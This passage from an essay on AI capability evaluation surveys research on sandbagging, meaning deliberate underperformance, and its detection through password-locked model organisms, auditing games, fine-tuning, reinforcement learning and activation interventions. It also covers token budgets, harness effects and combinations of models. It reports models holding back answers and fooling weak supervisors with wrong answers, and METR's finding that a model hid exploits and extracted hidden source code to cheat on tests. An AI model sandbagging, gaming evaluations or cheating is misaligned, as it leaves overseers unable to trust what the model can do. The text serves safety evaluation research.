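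Smooth trends across model sizes also provide evidence, mainly against deliberate underperformance. If performance rises steadily through a family of models but the largest falls well below the trend, evaluators have reason to suspect that it is underperforming on purpose. Redwood Research similarly argues that, because models usually do better on easier problems, a model that deliberately fails a few tasks may stand out, while one that fails many gives its developer more chances to train the behaviour away. This works less well for abilities that develop unpredictably. A smooth trend also cannot reveal a scaffold weakness that lowers every model's performance by a similar amount.

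Barnett and Thiergart restrict their claim to tests of observed behaviour, so it does not cover evidence from a model's internals. If researchers could show that a model lacks the computation a task requires, its disposition and the wording of the prompt would no longer matter. But a search of the internals that finds nothing has the same weakness as a failed prompt, unless researchers first show that the search succeeds on models that do have the ability. A capable model might also be able to manipulate its internal states to defeat a probe, a small program that reads them. Redwood Research gives this as an example of an ability that is hard to predict, so a model could hide the ability and its low score would not look suspicious.

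## Experiments that hide an ability and try to recover it

A capability bound should hold whatever the model's disposition, but a sandbagging model scores low because of its disposition, which may change once the model is in use. More trials cannot expose sandbagging (see the previous section), so researchers have looked for ways to recover the hidden ability.

A model can sandbag without scheming, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities in order to mislead auditors. Training meant to remove a dangerous skill might only hide it. Training a model to stop refusing might end its open refusals but leave it doing the requested tasks badly.

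Researchers know of few natural cases of a model hiding an ability, so they create their own. One team trains a capable model to underperform, and a second team tries to restore its full score. The trained model is called a model organism, which means a model with a known flaw that researchers can test their methods on. The usual design comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). The model is trained on good answers to prompts that contain a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that don't. It then performs well when the password is present and otherwise imitates the weaker model.

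The second team does not get the password. The first team uses it to confirm that the model still has the ability, which nobody can do in a real test. Papers usually report the share of the hidden performance that the second team recovers. If a model scores 20 per cent when locked and 60 per cent with the password, and the second team raises its score to 50 per cent, the team has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75 per cent.

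### What a few correct answers can unlock

Greenblatt and colleagues used models of about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. They locked the models on four main tasks, which were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers from GPT-4 or the answer keys to recover the hidden performance.

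On the three tasks that call for a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others, and in several cases training on one subject unlocked a subject with a different password. But training on a subject that was never locked did little to unlock the others.

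Recovery depended on good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their hidden performance, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. They point out that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw in 2024 from testing Claude 3 for weapons and hacking skills, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

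The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases in which nobody can write good answers but somebody can mark them. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems a round, and they trained it on the best 64 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance on both code tasks. It did worse on mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one was imitating could solve almost no problems, so there were almost no successes to reward.

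*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on password-locked models. Steering means adding a fixed quantity to a model's internal activity while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), which returned to the same models, reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, while steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it. Fine-tuning also requires the most from the evaluator, who needs correct answers and permission to change the model's parameters.

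Hofstätter and colleagues also introduced a harder model organism by adding circuit breaking to the password lock. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its internal activity, as well as its output, differs when the password is missing.

### Recovering an ability without detecting sandbagging

In these experiments the team trying to recover the ability knew that the model was hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, withheld that information. Their red team produced five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, capture-the-flag hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

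Two of the five models were sandbagging. Both started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and the red team trained them to imitate a version with about a ninth of the parameters. One, called Cedar, did badly on a wide range of tasks unless the prompt contained its password. The other, Oak, did badly only on the hacking exercises. The other three models were honest, though the red team had given some of them harmless quirks, such as switching between languages.

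The blue team first spent 160 person-hours investigating the models without being allowed to train them. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

In a second phase, of 80 person-hours, the blue team could also fine-tune the models on up to sixteen demonstrations from Claude, a stronger model. For each test it used only one transcript of Claude solving a problem, trained the model on it many times over, and kept whichever version scored best. Each time, Cedar scored higher than it did with its password. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking exercise. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

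Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but the blue team still got only two of its five verdicts right. This was partly because the same training also improved honest models, so a higher score afterwards was weak evidence of sandbagging. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team kept accusing it. A small reference model that the team knew to be honest gained 10 points on one set of reasoning puzzles.

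The score after training is the better estimate of what the model can do, whether the earlier shortfall came from sandbagging or from a clumsy prompt, so an evaluator who wants a limit on ability does not have to determine the cause. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers prioritise robust elicitation over detecting sandbagging, at least for now.

Two easier kinds of training did not work as substitutes. Training Cedar on a demonstration from one test often raised its scores on others; for example, a transcript about science added 17 points on the hacking exercises. But Oak held back on only one kind of task, and demonstrations from other tests did not raise its scores on that kind. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests also recovered nothing. The evaluators needed a correct answer to the kind of task on which the model was holding back. In a real test they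 would not know which kind that was, so they would have to train on every dangerous task they cared about.

Taylor and colleagues state that their results come with "No quantitative guarantees", since they had ten model organisms (counting those from a practice game) and one blue team. Two successes prove little, because a method that unlocked only 22 per cent of such models would still succeed on both about one time in twenty (the previous section's calculation in reverse).

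### When nobody can supply good answers

Evaluators may be less able than the model at many dangerous tasks. Ryd and colleagues (2026) built this gap into an experiment described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. Their red team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90 per cent of cases when its system prompt told it to. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. The blue team had ten answers it knew were correct, and otherwise relied on a supervisor weaker than the model, either GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The red team knew exactly how the blue team would train.

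Fine-tuning on the supervisor's answers, many of them wrong, recovered 85 to 94 per cent of full performance. With Llama as the supervisor, recovery in mathematics fell to 40 per cent. Fine-tuning on only the ten verified answers recovered 83 to 99 per cent, so a few correct answers worked better than many answers from a supervisor as weak as Llama.

Reinforcement learning on its own almost always failed. When the supervisor marked the answers, the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor, so its reward rose without any gain in accuracy. When the ten verified answers provided the reward, the model never tried a correct answer. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's answers first and then using reinforcement learning worked reliably, recovering 88 to 99 per cent even with Llama. According to The Decoder, the first stage broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, which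 gave the second stage correct attempts to reward.

These figures hold only if the model cannot tell training from ordinary use. When the researchers gave it cues that distinguished the two, and used the weaker supervisor, recovery fell from 88 to 36 per cent on mathematics and from 99 to 60 per cent on science. In some runs the model answered correctly in training and went on sandbagging afterwards. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants good work from the model, but it matters less to an evaluator who can mark the training answers, because those already reveal the ability. If nobody can mark the answers reliably, the evaluator cannot depend on them to reveal the ability.

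### Recovery through internal activity

Two papers from 2026 recover hidden abilities by intervening inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Le and colleagues record the activations while a model answers some questions honestly and again while it sandbags on them. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. They then measure how far along that direction the activations lie when the model is honest, and call this value t\*. While the sandbagging model is working, they replace its position along the direction with the honest one and leave the rest of the activation h as it was:

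> h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

They do this at a few layers, usually five, which an algorithm selects.

In one small model, the position was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the researchers moved it from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for more than half the distance and then jumped. According to the researchers, steering failed in *The Elicitation Game* because it added too little to cross this threshold.

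On school science questions, the method recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A figure above 100 means that the model scored slightly higher than it did with its password. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent on the same models. The method also recovered 99 and 94 per cent on two of the Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44 per cent on a third model, from Google's Gemma family.

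Le and colleagues needed no correct answers for this, but they did need recordings of honest behaviour, which may be as hard to get. They made theirs by running the locked models with the password. Between two and five pairs of recordings were enough, and recordings from a harmless subject, school science, recovered about 90 per cent of the hidden score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. When the researchers estimated the direction without the password, recovery dropped to about 28 per cent. The direction they found in a model that had merely been told to underperform recovered nothing in a model trained to do so.

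The multiple-choice locks may also have been an easy case. The locked and unlocked scores differed by 77 to 98 points, so every locked model must have scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the largest no more than 2 per cent. A model can be wrong that consistently only by using its knowledge of the right answer, so the locked models were still using that knowledge. A model can imitate a weaker one without doing this. Le and colleagues used locks of that sort for code, and recovered 92 to 105 per cent in three models built for programming and 39 per cent in a general one.

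The method failed against circuit breaking. On their own circuit-broken models, Le and colleagues recovered none of the hidden ability with it, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent, although the password still restored almost all of it. On a released model from *The Elicitation Game*, the method first appeared to recover 89 per cent, but much of the generated text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35 per cent when they required coherent answers.

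Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, intervene on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They measure which heads are active together and find that these links weaken within groups of heads when a model follows an instruction to underperform. Switching off the heads whose links weakened most raised the MMLU score of a sandbagging 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 24 to 53 per cent, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 22 per cent. Training small adjustments to the selected heads on four correct answers raised the score to 71 per cent, compared with 68 for fine-tuning the whole model.

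They then used the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, this time without the password. As a stand-in for honest behaviour, they wrote the opening words of the model's answer for it, which brings out part of the hidden ability. "Base" models have had only general training, and "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions. The accuracies below are in per cent.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
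|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer's opening words | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training adjustments to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, fine-tuning did much worse than starting the answer for the model. This is the clearest evidence against treating a failed fine-tuning run as proof that a model lacks an ability. But the test was unfavourable to fine-tuning, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four correct answers in their main experiments, all from MMLU, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. I read the result as a warning about small training runs on questions that differ from the test. An evaluator who fine-tunes should also try the simpler methods and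 take the highest score from any method.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning provides the strongest evidence available because the evaluator does not have to know why the model is underperforming. A prompt works only if it avoids the cause, and Le and colleagues' method requires honest behaviour from a model with the same kind of lock. Training on correct answers makes them more likely whether the cause is a password, an unfamiliar format or reluctance. With good demonstrations of the right task, fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden ability in nearly all of these experiments. The main exception was the circuit-broken models. If a model still fails after such training, it most likely lacks the ability.

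However, the demonstrations may not exist. Nobody can write an example answer to a task that is beyond every available person and model, and open-ended work such as research may have no agreed standard of correctness. Taylor and colleagues add that models trained to reason at length develop their own style, which demonstrations from another model could disrupt. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it requires a reliable judge and a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

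Fine-tuning can also raise a score too far, by teaching the model something it could not do before. After training on one winning game of noughts and crosses, most of the models in the auditing game scored close to 100 per cent on that test. Their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game it had seen. One demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, but the model's password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points may be skill that the demonstration taught, or skill the model already had that the password did not bring out.

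To tell whether training recovered a hidden ability or taught a new one, researchers can compare what the training contained with what the model can do afterwards. The hacking test had 78 exercises, and a transcript of one cannot contain the solutions to the other 77, though it can teach habits that help with all of them, such as how to call the tools. Researchers can also give the same training to an honest model of similar strength and see how much it improves. Interventions on activations give the clearest evidence. Le and colleagues write the same fixed value into the model for every question. That value contains no information about any particular answer, so any knowledge the model then displays must have been there already. In their tests, the same operation along a random direction recovered almost nothing.

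How much the distinction matters depends on the conditions attached to the capability bound. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a prompt that itself supplies the ability does not count. A request to translate like a professional is reasonable, and a prompt that includes a French dictionary is not. This definition suits a model that outsiders can reach only through the developer's service. If they can download the parameters, they can teach the model too, and an ability that takes one demonstration to acquire is as good as present. (The same question comes up when researchers retrain a model after unlearning.)

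For an evaluator who wants an upper limit on a model's abilities, mistaking a taught skill for a hidden one is safer than dismissing a hidden skill as taught. It makes the model look more capable than it was, which leads at worst to unnecessary safeguards. If the model still can't do the task after training that could have taught it, that is stronger evidence of inability than failure after training that could only have revealed an existing skill.

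### Whether locked models are too easy to unlock

In every recovery described here, researchers had trained or instructed the model to underperform. A model that underperforms for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock can be a simple rule, and that they had trained the hidden skill into their models shortly before locking it, which may have left it unusually easy to recover. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with aims of its own might resist unlocking, for instance by performing well wherever it suspects training and badly elsewhere.

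Several results bear on how large the difference might be. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models, of 18 million parameters, to apply chains of simple functions. They locked some models at the end of training and others from the beginning. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. It is reassuring that so few demonstrations could undo even the earlier locking, although models this small have no aims to protect. The circuit-broken models suggest a larger difference, since fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent in one set of them. So does the drop to 36 per cent when Ryd and colleagues' model could tell training from use.

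Le and colleagues also tested sandbagging without a password. They used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested a test, and varied the wording so that the model had to respond to the idea of a test rather than a fixed phrase. Their method recovered 99 per cent of the model's hidden score. In a variant with free-form answers, three of four models kept sandbagging after every edit that left their text fluent. Even the first model was trained to sandbag, so sandbagging that develops without such training remains untested.

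The artificial models may in some ways be a harder case than a model that chooses to sandbag. Red teams trained them to underperform without first thinking about it, so their written reasoning contained no sign of a plan. Taylor and colleagues think a current model that decided to sandbag would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and that anyone monitoring its reasoning might notice. Ryd and colleagues' red team also had full knowledge of the method it was trying to defeat, which a model in an ordinary test may not have.

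I think the objection is weak when a model underperforms by accident and strong when it does so strategically. A model that does badly because of shallow safety training or an awkward prompt closely resembles a password-locked model, and there is little reason to expect it to keep underperforming after training on good demonstrations. A model that can recognise training and has something to protect does not resemble a password-locked model, and the nearest experiment to that case is Ryd and colleagues' variant in which recovery fell sharply. More experiments with password-locked models will be of limited help, because a natural sandbagger has no password, so if training fails to improve it, nobody can check whether the ability was hidden or absent.

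The difference affects how strongly a failed recovery suggests that the ability is absent. Suppose evaluators start with even odds that a model has a dangerous ability, fine-tune it on good demonstrations, and see no improvement. The chance that the model has the ability falls to about 9 per cent if the method finds nine in ten hidden abilities, but only to about 38 per cent if it finds four in ten. The experiments with password-locked models suggest a rate of roughly nine in ten for models of that kind, but nobody yet has a figure for models that sandbag without being trained or told to.

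## Experiments that add tools, computing time and training

Even a model that does not hide its abilities can score well below what it could with better tools, more computing time or further training, as Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Researchers can express such a gain as the increase in computation during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, that would have raised the score by the same amount. According to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the 2023 work showed that specialised data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation.

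Goemans, who led the cyber safety-case template described earlier, wrote the newer paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They call these improvements non-model gains. *Inference gain* comes from letting a model compute for longer on a task. *Systems gain* comes from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. *Asset gain* comes from things that few people possess, such as classified information about software flaws. With different gains, the same parameters can perform differently in tests, so a capability bound has to state the tools and computing budget it assumes. It also needs a date, because outsiders keep inventing better scaffolds, and anyone can use a good one once someone publishes it.

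### Computing time per attempt

Evaluators usually cap the total number of tokens a model can read and write on each attempt. An attempt that reaches the cap counts as a failure, even if the model was close to finishing.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raised these caps to between ten and a thousand times their usual level. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added results from AISI's hacking tests, which allowed up to 100 million. When an attempt's history grew too long, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. It could also submit answers repeatedly. They deliberately kept the techniques simple, so the results are a lower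 limit on what the models can do with extra computing.

Scores on several tests kept rising when models were given far more tokens than evaluations usually allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two software tests by about 25 per cent. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker with one target can easily afford that, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several runs of each.

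AISI also expresses the effect as a change in the models' time horizon. This measure, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a stated reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs the agent six times on each task and reads the horizon off a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the task takes a human. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by sight.

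AISI calculated that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the leading models' 80 per cent horizon on its hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The measured trend over the past year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. AISI describes its 2.5-million-token limit as "relatively low".

A token cap affects long tasks first, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take a person longer. AISI estimates that a one-minute task requires thousands of tokens and a one-hour task requires millions. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Since serious attacks are usually long tasks, a test with a small token budget is especially likely to miss the abilities that must be absent for an inability argument to hold.

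Extra computing does not raise every score. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. The models in the hacking tests also received feedback when they succeeded. Such feedback is realistic for a break-in but much less so for a pathogen recipe, as Bay and Yearick's point about recognising a correct answer implies.

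Computing time is also an inefficient substitute for training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that scores eventually level off as computing time increases, for models from every period, and that models with more training do better with any given amount of computing time. It estimates that cutting training computation by nine-tenths requires about 25 times as much computation in use for the same performance.

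A failed test is more informative if the evaluators report how the score changed with the token budget. If the score was still rising when the tokens ran out, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If it had levelled off, the model may have reached its limit, although McFadyen and colleagues note that a time limit or poor handling of long histories can have the same effect. A flat curve may also be a poor guide to the next model. AISI reports that extra budget rarely helped in hacking tests until November 2025, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from failures. Newer models benefit from budgets that would not have helped older ones.

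### One model in two harnesses

The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares a model's performance, including how many actions it takes, with a human baseline. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, also called harnesses.

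The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same simple interface, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. These are the scores, with total costs rounded to the nearest $100, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

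| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

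More computing cannot explain the difference, because the adapter runs cost less at every setting. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter mainly added memory.

OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so that it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this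 finding.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model does with its provider's own features. The higher score matters for a capability bound, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will choose the harness that works better. Comparisons between models still require the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8 came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7.

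### When cheating counts as success

A measurement can also depend on which successes the evaluators accept. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what a task's secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

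| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Excluding the attempts makes the estimate very uncertain, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

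How to score a stolen answer depends on the ability being measured. A stolen answer is no evidence that the model can do a long piece of software engineering. But if the concern is cyberattacks, getting hold of source code that the evaluators had tried to hide is itself a success, so the standard method may understate what the model could do as an attacker. The figure of 270 hours does not measure that ability either, because it assigns the full length of a software task to a trick that may have been quick and may work only in METR's test environment.

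METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Its main measure was failing, and it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR had focused on capability because it considers capability, more than alignment, the important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. Its assessment of that limit therefore depended partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

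### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Further training by outsiders is part of the normal use of an open-weight model, and a developer can try to anticipate it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could train the model much further but could not build one like it from scratch.

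The researchers first trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it material that included questions developed with specialists. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared its results with those of OpenAI's o3 and, in biology, with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

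The biology training produced large gains, partly because the model no longer refused. The trained model was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the rest. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

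The hacking training made little difference. The model's slight improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Training on successful examples and choosing among several proposed actions added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which hacking exercises did not correct. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but they would be conspicuous on a live network.

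OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models that reach a level it calls High, which in biology means they can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group judged the trained model below High in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models.

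This is much better evidence for a capability bound than a test of the released model, because some of the biology tests would have measured that model's refusals instead of its capability. But the authors acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They also didn't train the rival open-weight models this way, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. In biology, the trained model was only narrowly below OpenAI's High threshold. It roughly matched o3, which OpenAI placed below High, but OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

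The comparison is out of date because o3 is no longer a frontier model. It is the oldest of the twelve models in McFadyen and colleagues' study. The newest, an April 2026 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. AISI's tests differ from those on which every model in OpenAI's study scored zero, so the scores are not directly comparable.

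If better models are available, gpt-oss adds less to what an attacker could do. But later models can also supply better training material, so the worst case for gpt-oss itself may have risen even though its parameters have not changed. To train it, Wallace and colleagues used o3 to plant errors in laboratory protocols for practice, and used successful hacking runs from a precursor of o3 as examples. The experiments with password-locked models showed that better demonstrations can bring out more ability.

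Wallace and colleagues warn that if each new open-weight model is compared only with existing ones, a series of releases could move the whole field past the threshold, even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. They recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

### Three ways to separate ability from opportunity

Some additions are easy to classify. A saved password is an opportunity because it gives anyone who has it the same access, and skill at arithmetic is an ability because the model keeps it wherever it runs. Most of the additions in these experiments are harder to classify. A search engine supplies facts that the model lacks, but only if the model knows what to look for. Memory let Astra build on its earlier reasoning, but Astra had done that reasoning itself.

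*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity, such as its parameters and version, from its operational context, which includes tools, settings and the computing budget. If ability belongs to the parameters alone, Astra had the same ability in both harnesses, and the Standard harness brought out less of it. This definition suits a model that anyone can download or that a thief might copy, because an attacker who has the parameters chooses everything else.

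The difficulty is that the context can supply the ability being tested. A weak model that is allowed to forward every question to a strong one will "reliably succeed" at whatever the strong one can do. Greenblatt and colleagues' rule against prompts that supply the ability themselves would exclude this case, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a code interpreter. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run its own programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then added code for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. The interpreter only ran the programs, but they would have been useless without it. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

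When success requires both ability and opportunity, an evaluator cannot separate their contributions by removing one at a time. If a model fails without the interpreter, and the interpreter achieves nothing without a model that can program, removing either one eliminates the whole gain. AISI's results on computing budgets also show that the value of an opportunity depends on the model's ability to use it, since the same extra tokens help newer models more than older ones.

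The evaluator can instead attribute abilities to the model together with its harness, tools and budget, as Sharkey and colleagues largely do. Astra in the Standard harness and Astra in the adapter are then two systems with different abilities. A claim about such a system is definite and describes what the evaluators tested, but it no longer applies once someone changes a component. It suits a service whose configuration the developer controls, and is much less informative about an open-weight model, which has no fixed configuration.

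Ability can be defined by **what the model could obtain for itself**, following Sharkey and colleagues' idea of reachable capabilities. A missing password then doesn't count as a limit if the model can find it in a file. GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden source code would count as part of its ability, because it obtained the code without help. This definition is appropriate for an agent that might pursue its own aims, but it makes inability hardest to establish, because the evaluator has to know everything the environment contains. Several incidents, discussed later, began with more access than the evaluators had intended. The definition also excludes anything a human accomplice might provide.

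None of these lines suits every threat, so the choice should depend on who might cause the harm. For a thief who copies the parameters, the bound has to cover any tools and training the thief could afford. For a customer, it has to cover the service and whatever the customer can connect to it, and for an autonomous agent, whatever the agent could acquire. Once a claim specifies those conditions, it doesn't matter whether memory or search counts as ability or opportunity, because the claim covers both.

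### Combinations of limited models

Even careful bounds on separate systems do not add up to a bound on all of them together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with a deliberately small example. Suppose that a forbidden result f requires two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, at the same time:

> {u₁, u₂} → f

An agent with only u₁ cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two can reach it together. Testing each agent separately would correctly show that neither can reach f alone.

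Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. The paper reports that 42.6 per cent of a sample of recorded tasks involving several tools contained steps with more than one simultaneous requirement. Such dependencies are therefore common in ordinary work, but the figure does not measure how often models that are harmless separately become dangerous together. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods. The proof still shows that safe components do not guarantee a safe system.

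A human attacker can exploit the same gap by dividing a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this in biology by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 trained not to refuse, which stood in for what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up requests. To cover combinations in general, an evaluator would have to test a model alongside the best other models and tools an attacker could obtain, and these change with every release.

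### Limiting what surrounds the model

If ability is this hard to pin down, a developer or customer can limit the surroundings instead. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose this in Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*. They set capabilities and propensities aside, because researchers do not yet understand well how these contribute to loss of control, and concentrate on factors outside the system:

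- *Deployment context* is the purpose of the system and the environment in which it runs. Critical infrastructure, the military and AI research call for particular care, as do places where one failure could set off others.
- *Affordances* has the same meaning as in Sharkey and colleagues' framework. For each one, the organisation should ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible.
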